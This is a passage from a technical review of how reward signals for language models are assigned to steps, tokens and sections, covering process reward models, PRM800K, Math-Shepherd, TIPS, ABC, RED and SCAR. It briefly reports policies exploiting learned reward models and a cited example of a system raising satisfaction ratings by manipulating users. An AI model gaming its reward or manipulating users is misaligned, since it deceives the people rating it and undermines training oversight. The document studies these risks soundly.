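*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained reward models on preferences implied by edits, and these models reached 74% accuracy on a test of writing quality. However, people who correct a draft for their own use may fix only what bothers them most. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) simulated such users with a language model that addressed only some of its preferences in each edit. It then measured how much a more thorough simulated user had to change in new summaries, relative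 to the length of each summary. Training a model to imitate the partial edits barely lowered this ratio (0.93, against 0.94 without training), while DPO alone lowered it to 0.83 and combining the two lowered it to 0.36. However, the researchers had to trim the output of both DPO and the combination because the models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit.

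## Labelling each step of a mathematical solution

It is easier to tell a fault from a matter of taste in a mathematical solution than in a draft, where an editor's reason for a change is often unclear. A step in a solution usually either follows from the previous steps or doesn't, and a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Researchers have therefore used mathematics to test what labelling the parts of a response adds to labelling the whole.

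### A right answer by a wrong step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example from a model they trained on school arithmetic. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model multiplied 3 by 2 and got six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12.

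Because the answer is correct, outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result, gives the solution full marks. Training then makes the whole solution more likely, including the sentence about two days in a day. Process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, marks the first step as correct and the second as wrong.

The outcome label in this example clearly refers to the final answer. When the answer is wrong, the label doesn't identify which step caused the error, which is a credit assignment problem. Experiments on mathematics therefore reveal more about credit assignment than about referent ambiguity.

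### The first comparison

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. One version learned to imitate solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because every step is a target. Another learned only from its own solutions that reached the right answer, which is outcome supervision. Each version attempted every test problem 96 times, and its most common answer was scored. The error rates were close, at 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for outcome supervision.

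The two models differed more in the reasoning behind their right answers. Among solutions with the right final answer, annotators found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitation model's and 19.8% of the other model's. These figures are rough. The second is 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if it counts when either did.

The researchers also trained two reward models. For the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Each reward model then chose among the imitation model's attempts. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing a wrong step fell to 3.5% with the process reward model and 4.4% with the outcome reward model, a negligible difference.

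The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They also warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

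### PRM800K and the value of a location

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with many more labels and harder problems, taken from mathematics competitions. People read solutions by a model based on GPT-4 and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

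For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This rule saved work and made the comparison with outcome supervision easier to interpret. Both kinds of feedback show whether a solution contains a mistake, but only process supervision shows where the first one is. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its location provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, while a verdict of right or wrong provides at most one bit.

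In the largest test, each reward model picked the attempt it rated highest out of 1,860 at each problem. Lightman and colleagues report that the process reward model's choice was right for 78.2% of problems and the outcome reward model's for 72.4%, while taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. But the two reward models had trained on different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times as large and chosen at random. The process model trained mostly on solutions with wrong answers that an earlier reward model had rated highly, so each of these contained a mistake that the earlier model had missed.

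To remove this difference, the researchers used the large process reward model in place of the annotators. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, with either step labels or whole-solution labels from the large model. The models trained on step labels did clearly better at every dataset size. Those trained on whole-solution labels based on the final answer did worst, probably because these labels rewarded solutions like the one about face masks.

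Unlike the experiment with sentence marks in question answering, this one separates the value of location from that of error types, and it shows that location alone helps a reward model. Lightman and colleagues explain the result by credit assignment. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so a reward model learns little from another label marking a whole solution wrong. Lightman and colleagues also suggest that Uesato and colleagues found so little difference because a few step labels are about as useful as many outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appears when there are more of them. However, a model rather than people supplied the labels in the controlled comparison, and the reward models only chose among finished solutions, so the study doesn't show what happens when a policy trains on their scores.

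Even a label on a single step can be ambiguous. Annotators could use "negative" for a step that was incorrect or unreasonable, and "neutral" for one that was subtly misleading or technically valid but a poor idea. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, which suggests that the researchers didn't expect complete agreement even on algebra.

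### Sampling continuations instead of asking people

Human step labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a procedure that needs only the correct final answer. For each step, a language model called the completer takes the solution up to and including that step and finishes it several times. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any continuation does and 0 otherwise.

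Suppose a box holds 24 pencils, and Ana buys three boxes and gives away 15 pencils. She has 57 left, but a solution arrives at 67. With eight continuations from each step, the labels might be:

| Step | Correct? | Continuations that reach 57 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three boxes hold 3 × 24 = 72 pencils. | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| After the gift, 72 − 15 = 67 remain. | No | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
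| So Ana has 67 pencils left. | No | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

In one continuation, the completer corrected the wrong subtraction, so the hard label marks that step as correct and places the error one step too late. In the solution about face masks, sampling would probably miss the error altogether, because the wrong step already ends with the right answer.

Math-Shepherd reports that, with four continuations per step, the hard labels were right for 86% of 160 steps that the researchers also labelled by hand. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate, because a wrong step is labelled correct if even one continuation reaches the right answer. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 34% with four continuations (1 − 0.9⁴) and 57% with eight.

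If a problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only one time in ten from a correct step, that step also has a 57% chance of a positive label with eight continuations. No number of continuations can distinguish this step from the wrong one, because the completer's success rate is the same from both. The labels measure the chance that a particular completer will eventually succeed, which depends on the difficulty of the problem and the skill of the completer as well as on the step.

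Comparing each step with the text before it removes some of the effect of difficulty. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) does this for models that write software tests. The researchers inspected 450 of the step labels and corrected 46, or about 10%.

If the aim is to get more answers right, it makes sense to train a policy on the chance of eventual success. The value model in PPO is trained to predict this chance, and the change in it after a step is a natural measure of that step's credit. Math-Shepherd trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, and its accuracy on competition problems rose from 28.6% to 31.3% with an outcome reward model and to 33.0% with step rewards. But a label that measures a step's credit is a poor substitute for a judgement of its reasoning.

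Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the difference by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of step labels and testing each version in two ways. In the first test, the model picked the best of eight solutions. In the second, ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step or report that there was none. ProcessBench uses an F1 score, which is high only if a model both locates errors and accepts sound solutions.

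| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best of eight: right answers | Finding the first error: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The labels rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The gaps in the first test are small, and choosing the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than all three reward models. The gaps are clear in the second test, where human labels worked best despite having less than a third of the data.

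Picking the best of eight solutions is a weak test of step checking because only the final answer counts, so a reward model is not penalized for giving a high score to a solution with wrong steps and a right answer. ProcessBench includes 259 such solutions to very hard problems. A model trained on PRM800K located the error in 28.2% of them, and one trained on the original Math-Shepherd labels located it in 1.2%.

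Difficulty also affected the results. The reward model trained on the 860,000 sampled labels accepted 91.2% of sound solutions to school problems but only 54.4% on the hardest set. With human labels, acceptance never fell below 86%. A completer that often failed after correct steps would produce this pattern. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels had the opposite fault. It accepted 95% of sound solutions to the hardest problems but located only 4% of the errors, so sampled labels can make a checker too harsh or too lenient.

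Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions for which sampling and an AI judge agreed on the error's location. The remaining data, about 40% of the original set, worked about as well as the full set with the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on data filtered the same way from a larger starting set had an F1 of 73.5.

### The case against step labels

DeepSeek chose not to use step labels for its R1 reasoning model (2025), which learned mathematics mainly from whether its final answers were right. The company's report gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to check, since models label them unreliably and people can't label enough of them. And a policy trained against a learned reward model comes to exploit it, while retraining the reward model takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek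 acknowledges that process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions, the use Lightman and colleagues tested.

Better automatic labels have since weakened the second reason, but the third still applies. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same objection, that a learned step checker brings back opportunities for exploitation that a mechanical check of the answer had removed.

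There is also a theoretical argument that step labels may be unnecessary. Jia and colleagues (2025) proved that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step labels, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. However, Emadi (2026) proved in *The Critical Horizon* that the data needed to judge early steps from outcomes can grow exponentially with the number of steps that follow.

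Emadi's argument starts from the fact that good and bad early steps can lead to similar later situations. Let η, a number between 0 and 1, bound how much of the difference between two situations survives each step. In a process of H steps, the trace of step t in the final outcome then shrinks at least as fast as η^(H − t). With n examples and an initial signal of strength Δ², outcomes can reveal the quality of a step only if it lies within about

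ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps of the end. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. For n = 10,000, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, it is 47 steps. Doubling the number of examples adds only about four more, but raising η to 0.90 extends the horizon to 72.

The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about coverage. Jia and colleagues assume bounded concentrability, which means that no policy under consideration visits a situation vastly more often than it appears in the training data. Emadi notes that the ratio of these two frequencies grows exponentially in long reasoning chains. Suppose the model that produced the data makes the right choice at each step 80% of the time, and each sequence of choices leads to a different situation. A policy that always chooses correctly completes the right ten-step solution about nine times as often as that model. For fifty steps, the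 ratio is about 70,000. A guarantee that requires a small ratio is therefore useful for short solutions but not very informative about long ones.

Emadi's theorem has its own important assumption, that the outcome is the only evidence about whether a step was valid. This may well be true for someone inspecting finished silicon wafers, one of Emadi's examples. But a language model trained on a lot of mathematics has some information about what a valid step looks like before it gets any outcome labels.

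### Learning to check steps from verdicts alone

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) use that prior knowledge in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, TIPS, a model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then gives a verdict on the whole. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not. The step labels don't affect the reward. GRPO then gives every token in the response the same advantage, so the training signal is as coarse as in the whole-response methods.

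TIPS raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2 using 3,200 solutions labelled only right or wrong. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues got 56.5 from human step labels with an older model, and GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training for the task. Written reasoning appears essential. On a related 4-billion-parameter model, TIPS reached 77.7, while two older methods that learn step scores from outcome labels without written reasoning reached 26.7 and 28.6 with the same 3,200 solutions.

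Fan and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning reveals about the correctness of the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(outcome) − H(verdict errors) − H(outcome given the steps).

Each H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains given what the model can tell before it reasons. If half of the solutions are right and the model can't tell which without reasoning, the first term is 1. If 10% of its verdicts are wrong, the second term is 0.47. In mathematics, correct steps nearly guarantee a correct answer, so the third term is close to zero and the reasoning must contain at least about 0.53 bits about the steps. If the steps predicted the outcome only 88% of the time, the third term would be 0.53 and this minimum would fall to zero.

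The bound cannot exceed one bit, because a verdict has only two values. One bit can show whether a solution contains an error, but not which of ten steps contains it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can locate errors. That claim depends on the ProcessBench results and on what the model had learned before TIPS.

The theory does correctly predict weaker results where steps and outcomes are less closely tied. When agents used tools over several turns, the same 4-billion-parameter model located the first error in 49.1% of cases after training, up from 43.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model became less accurate on one of the four agent tests.

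The results of a smaller study seem to favour process rewards, but it didn't test whether assigning rewards to particular steps helps. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used GRPO to train a model with half a billion parameters on school problems. The model got 63.7% of answers right when rewarded for correct intermediate calculations, compared with 53.8% when rewarded for the final answer. The process reward was the share of steps that matched a reference solution, averaged into one score for the whole response. Under either reward, therefore, all tokens in a response shared one advantage. The gain came from partial credit, which can distinguish a nearly right solution from a hopeless one when both have the wrong answer.

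Partial credit didn't make the reasoning sounder. In a check of 45 problems, 22% of solutions had valid reasoning under the process reward, compared with 40% under the outcome reward, although the abstract states that process rewards lead to more valid steps. The process-trained model also wrote longer solutions and sometimes repeated steps. A reward that was 90% process and 10% outcome did better on validity (60%) and nearly as well on accuracy (61.1%). A sample of 45 problems is too small to rank the rewards reliably by validity, but the results are a reason for caution about averaged step scores.

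### Where an error shows and where it began

A label can have a precise location and still point to the wrong step. Suppose a shirt costs £40 after a 20% discount, and a model works out the original price:

1. The discount was 20% of £40, which is £8.
2. The original price was £40 + £8 = £48.
3. Check: 20% off £48 is £38.40, which doesn't match £40.

The error is in step 1, which takes 20% of the wrong price. But the multiplication is correct and the step sounds plausible, so a reader in a hurry may accept steps 1 and 2 and not notice a problem until step 3, which is the only sound step in the solution.

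Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, distinguish the step where an error begins from the step where it becomes visible. Most checkers read forwards and test whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Wang and colleagues also check whether each step gives a sound basis for the next one. In the shirt example, a checker that had accepted steps 1 and 2 could now flag step 2, because the check in step 3 doesn't confirm it. This flag is closer to the origin of the error but still one step late.

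They prove that answers to the first question alone can't always identify where an inconsistency first becomes detectable. To find the origin, their method, PRO, divides suspicious passages into smaller steps, shortlists possible origins and compares them using rewritten steps. The distinction matters because checkers are fallible. A perfect forward checker would have rejected step 1 of the shirt solution, because nothing in the problem supports taking 20% of the sale price.

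The gap also creates a risk for datasets such as PRM800K. An annotator who misses the true origin of an error labels that step positive and continues until a later step looks wrong. Training then rewards the step that caused the error. The rule of stopping at the first error makes this harder to notice, because nobody examines the steps that follow.

The same gap exists in prose. For example, the wrong opening year in the Suez history follows from an earlier wrong date for the start of digging.

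### From solutions to prose

Some of these findings should carry over to long answers in prose. Finding one fault in a long text is hard in prose as well as in algebra, so the controlled comparison by Lightman and colleagues gives good reason to expect that correctly locating faults for a reward model will help it there too. The work by Zhang and colleagues shows that researchers should directly test whether a reward model can find faults, since a model can pick good responses without having that ability.

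The rule of labelling only up to the first wrong step transfers less well to prose. It works for proofs because one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. For the same reason, Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. Emadi points out that a chain of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable is entirely correct only 37% of the time. But a forty-sentence history with one wrong date is still useful, and a second wrong date in sentence 30 is a separate fault that should get its own label. Annotators of prose would have to read to the end, and someone would have to decide how much each fault matters.

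Judgements about prose are also less certain. *PRO-Step* (2026) tests step labels for models that search for information before they answer a question. One AI model labelled the steps, and a stronger one audited the labels. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.82 on answers, 0.52 on searches and 0.12 on whether a reasoning step added anything new and useful. The last figure is imprecise because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but someone rating an essay has to make a similar judgement about a paragraph.

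A more basic obstacle for automatic step labels is that Math-Shepherd and TIPS both need a trustworthy verdict on the finished response. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that such a verdict is possible for mathematics and code but usually not for creative writing and open-ended questions. A company could sample forty endings to a half-written essay and score them with a reward model, but the sentence labels would inherit the reward model's mistakes, including any confusion about what its human raters had objected to.

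TIPS and the outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues learned to recognise wrong steps because wrong steps usually lead to a wrong answer. In prose, a fault can raise the rating. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a system that earns higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. In a milder case, crowdworkers mistook assertive answers for accurate ones. A model trained on such ratings to check sentences could learn to mark confident false claims as correct and honest hedges as errors.

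## Dividing one score among the words of a response

Marked spans and step labels require a person or program to judge the parts of a response, but most preference data contain only judgments of whole responses. Reward redistribution works with these judgments by dividing the reward model's single score among the parts of the response. Different methods base the division on attention weights, changes in a running score, or Shapley values.

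### Attention weights

A reward model is usually a transformer, a network that builds its representation of each token by drawing on other tokens in varying proportions, known as attention weights. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used these weights to divide the score. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights from the network's last layer at the point where it computes the score. It then rescales them so that the weights on the response add up to 1. If α_t is the weight on token t and R is the score,

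credit_t = α_t × R.

The credits add up to R because the weights add up to 1. Engineers can also distribute only part of the score this way and leave the rest at the last token, which keeps the same total. The network computes the weights anyway, so ABC adds almost no computation.

Attention weights are never negative, so every credit has the same sign as the score. Suppose the Suez history with the wrong year scores −2, and the sentence with the wrong year gets 10% of the attention. That sentence receives a credit of −0.2, and the 39 accurate sentences share the other −1.8.

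### Changes in the running score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, applied the reward model's scoring step at every token instead of only the last, which gives a running score for the response so far. Each token's credit is the change it causes:

credit_t = r(prompt, tokens 1 to t) − r(prompt, tokens 1 to t − 1).

The credits add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone, because the intermediate scores cancel, as they did for the sentence rewards in the earlier toxicity experiment.

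RED can give negative credit to part of a good response, but it assigns the penalty where the reward model first reacts to a problem, which may be after the sentence where the error began.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, treated the segments of a response as the players. With N segments, the credit for segment i is

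credit_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here S runs over every set of segments that leaves out i, |S| is the number of segments in S, and v(S) is the reward model's score when blanks replace every segment outside S. The first bracket is the share of possible orders in which exactly the segments in S come before i. The credit for i is therefore its average effect on the score over all possible orders of adding the segments.

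Suppose segment A alone scores 0.2, B alone scores 0.6, both together score 0.5, and neither scores 0:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The credits add up to the original 0.5. A has some value alone but slightly reduces the value of B, as a vague opening might weaken a precise answer. RED would use only the order in which the policy wrote the segments.

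The segment scores add up exactly to the response's score because SCAR sets the value of an empty response to 0. If the reward model would actually give an empty response −2, each segment of a ten-segment response has an extra −0.2 in its score that is unrelated to its content.

Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of segments: 1,024 scores for ten sentences and about a trillion for forty. SCAR therefore uses phrases or sentences instead of tokens in longer responses. It also approximates Shapley values with Owen values, which arrange the segments in nested groups. When SCAR calculates a segment's value, it adds or removes the groups outside that segment's own only as whole blocks, so the number of scores grows with the square of the number of segments.

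### What a fixed total guarantees

If the credits for each response add up to its original score, the highest-scoring response stays the same. RED's total differs from the original score by the score of the prompt, but that difference is the same for every response to the prompt. All three papers conclude that redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged.

That conclusion holds for a learner that maximises the total, but an unchanged total doesn't guarantee that PPO will find the same policy. PPO evaluates each token using only the rewards from that token onwards, which assumes that later text can't change earlier rewards. RED satisfies this assumption because each running score depends only on the text so far, but ABC and SCAR don't. In the Shapley example, A's credit would have been 0.2 if the response had ended after A, and adding B cut it to 0.05. B raised the real score by 0.3, but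 PPO would use a reward of 0.45 for it.

### Gains in training

Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with ABC, with an even split of the score over all tokens, and with standard training, which gives the whole score at the last token. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, reports the results in full. These are the average scores that the reward models gave the trained policies:

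| Task | Score at the end | Even split | ABC | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Helpful dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

SCAR came first on every task. Its lead was smaller when AI judges compared the texts. They preferred its summaries to those from standard training 61.2% of the time, and its dialogue answers 56.3% of the time. SCAR also needs more computation per step. On summaries, the version that divides the score among tokens gained less reward per hour of computing than ABC, while the version that uses phrases gained more than the alternatives. That comparison used one training run per method.

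During Chan and colleagues' dialogue runs, standard training averaged 5.78, an even split 6.44 and ABC 6.55. Cao and colleagues later used the same code for this task, but in their runs both ABC and the even split did worse than standard training. The benefit of spreading the score evidently depends on the details of the training run.

In the original experiment, the even split also accounted for 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point gain, although it contains no information about which tokens mattered. ABC's answers did beat those from standard training in 69.3% of comparisons by an AI judge, but Chan and colleagues don't report that comparison for the even split.

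RED's results depend on the starting model. On question answering with the original LLaMA 7B, RED's policy had an average reward of 3.48, compared with 1.46 for ordinary PPO and −0.43 for ABC. In GPT-4's comparisons with the starting model, RED won 59.5% of cases and lost 20.5%, while ordinary PPO won 33.5% and lost 31.5%. With Llama 3 8B, RED again raised the reward, from 3.97 to 5.63, but its lead over the starting model in GPT-4's comparisons was 13 points, barely more than ordinary PPO's 12.5.

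### Sentences and learned segments

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a token is too small to judge, since it may be only a piece of a word. They start a new segment wherever a language model is especially unsure of the next token, on the theory that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of the next phrase. Their reward model scores each segment, and the response's score is the average. Training applies the usual Bradley–Terry loss to these averages, so it needs only ordinary preference pairs.

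AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, and corrects the score for length. On this benchmark, the policy trained with segment rewards scored 31.1%, compared with 27.8% for token rewards, 27.1% for whole-response rewards and 25.6% for sentence rewards. Much of the segment method's gain depends on correcting the rewards for where in the response a segment occurs. With no rescaling of the rewards, the method scored only 19.6%, close to the starting model's 18.9%.

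*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores sentences instead. The method takes the change in the running score over each sentence, as RED does over each token, and multiplies it by a learned weight. Without the weights, the changes would add up to an ordinary whole-response score. The reward model chose the better response in 80.7% of pairs on RewardBench, against 78.0% for an ordinary reward model. A policy trained with it won 58.5% of comparisons against one trained on whole-response scores, but only 51.4% after correcting for length.

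Learning scores for segments doesn't remove the ambiguity in the labels. When a response's score is the plain average of its segment scores, each preference pair still moves all of those segment scores by the same amount, as it does when the response's score is their sum.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, make the most explicit case against ever finer rewards. People judge a claim, a refusal or a tone, they argue, and these usually occupy a sentence or more. A preference over whole responses is also noisy, and dividing it more finely than people judge can amplify the noise. Their method therefore divides the score in two stages:

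1. It replaces each sentence with several variants and measures how the reward model's score changes. A bargaining rule from game theory turns these measurements into a share of the score for each sentence.
2. A small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens, with weights that are positive and add up to 1.

The credits add up to the original score at both stages. But every share is positive, so S2T-RLHF has the same limitation as ABC. In a response with a negative score, even the best sentence gets a penalty.

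In training runs with a 9-billion-parameter model, dividing the score only among tokens was more prone to early instability than dividing it only among sentences, especially with aggressive settings. By the end of training, however, the token version had earned more reward than the sentence version, and the two-stage version had earned the most. The evidence supports caution about unstable training more than a general rule that sentences are the right unit. According to an AI judge, the two-stage method beat ABC by 51.5% to 38.0%, but beat SCAR by only about 48% to 43%.

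### Scoring unfinished text

RED and SCAR both use a reward model to score incomplete responses, although it was trained only on complete ones. Several experiments suggest that ordinary reward models do this badly. When Yin and colleagues used one to score segments, training lowered their policy's AlpacaEval result to 14.4%. Qiu and colleagues trained one policy on the changes in an ordinary reward model's score from one sentence to the next, much as RED does with tokens. The policy trained with their own method beat it in 76.5% of comparisons, but beat a policy trained on whole-response scores by a much smaller margin.

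Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested whether reward models could pick the better of two responses from the first half of each. Ordinary models of several sizes were right 48% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%, compared with 84% to 94% on full responses.

Nikulkov's remedy, temporally coherent reward modelling, adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss. With r_k for the running score after token k and r_K for the final score, they are

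a × Σ (r_k − r_K)² and b × Σ (r_(k−1) − r_k)².

The first penalty applies to running scores that differ from the final score, and the second to jumps between neighbouring tokens. In both, training moves only the earlier score towards the later one. Each running score is computed without the rest of the response, so the prediction that minimises the first penalty is the average final score of responses that begin with the same tokens. PPO's value model is trained to predict the same quantity. Accuracy on half-responses rose to 88.9% for the largest model, with no loss on full responses.

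In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The new model's running score drops sharply at the 10 and then partly recovers, while an ordinary model's score fluctuates throughout.

Better running scores didn't produce a better policy, though. Nikulkov used the new model in PPO both to score finished responses and to replace most of the separate value model. An AI judge preferred the resulting policy's answers in 33.7% of comparisons and those of a standard PPO policy in 34.3%. The benefit was more efficient training. The least resource-intensive version, which used one frozen model for both jobs, cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%.

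Gradient-based attribution doesn't require scoring unfinished responses. It measures how much the score would change if the numbers that represent each token changed slightly. One version, integrated gradients, adds up these effects along a path from a neutral input to the actual response. The resulting credits can be positive or negative, and they sum to the difference between the two scores. The intermediate points on the path aren't real text, so the reward model may still be scoring inputs unlike those it was trained on. Chan and colleagues suggest a related technique, DeepLIFT, to avoid ABC's restriction that all tokens in a response receive credit of the same sign, but warn that it would take much more computation.

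### Precise credit for the wrong feature

All these methods explain what the reward model responded to, which may differ from what the person judged. In the earlier example, the reward model learned to penalise a harmless caveat because it couldn't detect false claims. If the caveat lowers any answer's score by 1 and the wrong year has no effect, SCAR would give the caveat −1 and the wrong year 0, because the Shapley formula gives no credit to a segment that never changes the score. This would divide the reward model's score correctly but misidentify the reader's complaint. Because the penalty would fall directly on the caveat, the policy would probably learn to drop it sooner than under standard training.

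Because the method keeps each response's total score fixed, any mistakes in those scores remain. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. ABC makes a reward easier to optimise, which could also make it easier to exploit, although they saw no more exploitation than in standard training.

Redistribution can still be worthwhile if the reward model is reasonably good, because denser rewards often make training faster and steadier. On film reviews, ABC reached standard training's best score in fewer than half as many steps. When Chan and colleagues required longer reviews, up to 160 tokens, standard training often broke down, while training with the denser rewards remained stable. But they hadn't searched widely for settings that might have kept standard training stable.

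But the even split was also stable on the longer reviews, so these results don't show that the credits were accurate. In an experiment with RED, Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's credit, as large as the normal variation between tokens, and adjusted the last token to keep the total the same. The policy still did better than with a single reward at the end. Because the total is unchanged, the sum of the rewards from any token onwards is off only by the noise added to earlier tokens, which can't favour one choice of next token over another. A policy can therefore improve even when the credits are a poor guide to which words mattered.

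A direct test would compare the credits with passages that people had marked. The main experiments on ABC, RED and SCAR instead evaluate the policies trained with the credits. Among these studies, Nikulkov's comes closest to a direct test by using ProcessBench, which measures how well a model locates errors in mathematical solutions. ABC had an F1 score of 24.7. A temporally coherent model of the same size, trained on solutions labelled only by their final answers, scored 44.9, and a much larger model trained on step labels scored 78.3. Prose would probably be a harder test, because ratings of prose are less closely tied to errors than final answers in mathematics are.

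Researchers can also study which words a reward model scores highly without dividing up any response. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models trained for similar purposes gave their highest scores to quite different tokens, and the models tended to overvalue common tokens. One-token answers are unusual inputs for a reward model, so the rankings may not carry over to full responses. But the disagreements suggest that credits computed from one reward model may reflect that particular model as much as the human preferences it was trained on.

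Credits can at least reveal such habits before training starts. A developer who sees a large penalty on every caveat would know to ask people whether they mind caveats.

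## Scoring long reports by section and by claim

If an overall score doesn't capture what a person objected to, dividing that score among the parts of the response can't recover it. Another approach is to judge each part directly, as researchers do with the steps of a mathematical solution. In a long report, the parts could be its sections or its factual claims.

### Eight versions of one section

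Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, trained models to write reports one section at a time. They used 1,378 research questions, each with an outline of three to six sections. For each section, the model received the question, the outline and reference text for all the earlier sections, then wrote eight versions. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each version from 0 to 5 on each of three criteria: adherence to the section's title, coherence with the earlier text, and relevance to the question. The reward was the average of the three scores, and GRPO computed the advantages within each group of eight versions.

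Suppose seven versions of a section on the building of the Suez Canal score 4, and the eighth, which digresses to the pyramids, scores 2.6. The eighth gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others about +0.4. All eight follow the same earlier text, so differences between earlier sections can't affect these advantages.

A single score for a whole report combines the scores of all its sections. If the scores of T sections vary independently and by the same amount, each section accounts for only 1/T of the variance in their total. For any one section of a five-section report, the other four account for four-fifths of the variance in the score.

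The feedback still locates problems only broadly, because sections averaged about 1,480 tokens and every token in a section gets the same advantage. None of the three scores measures factual accuracy, so a section that wrongly gives 1896 as the year the canal opened could get full marks.

### How much of the gain comes from location

These are three models' overall scores on DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced both these scores and the training rewards.

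| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.49 | 26.09 | 35.85 |
| None, but best of eight reports | 34.80 | 26.85 | 35.92 |
| One score per report | 33.42 | 27.60 | 36.03 |
| One overall score per section | 34.55 | 29.55 | 36.48 |
| Three scores per section | 35.61 | 31.16 | 38.84 |

Section scores did best throughout, but the table overstates the benefit of tying each score to one part of the report. The judge scored whole reports on usability, relevance and fluency, so the last row differs from the third in the criteria as well as in how much text each score covers. On Qwen3-32B, moving to one overall score per section added only 0.45 points, and splitting that score into three added another 2.36.

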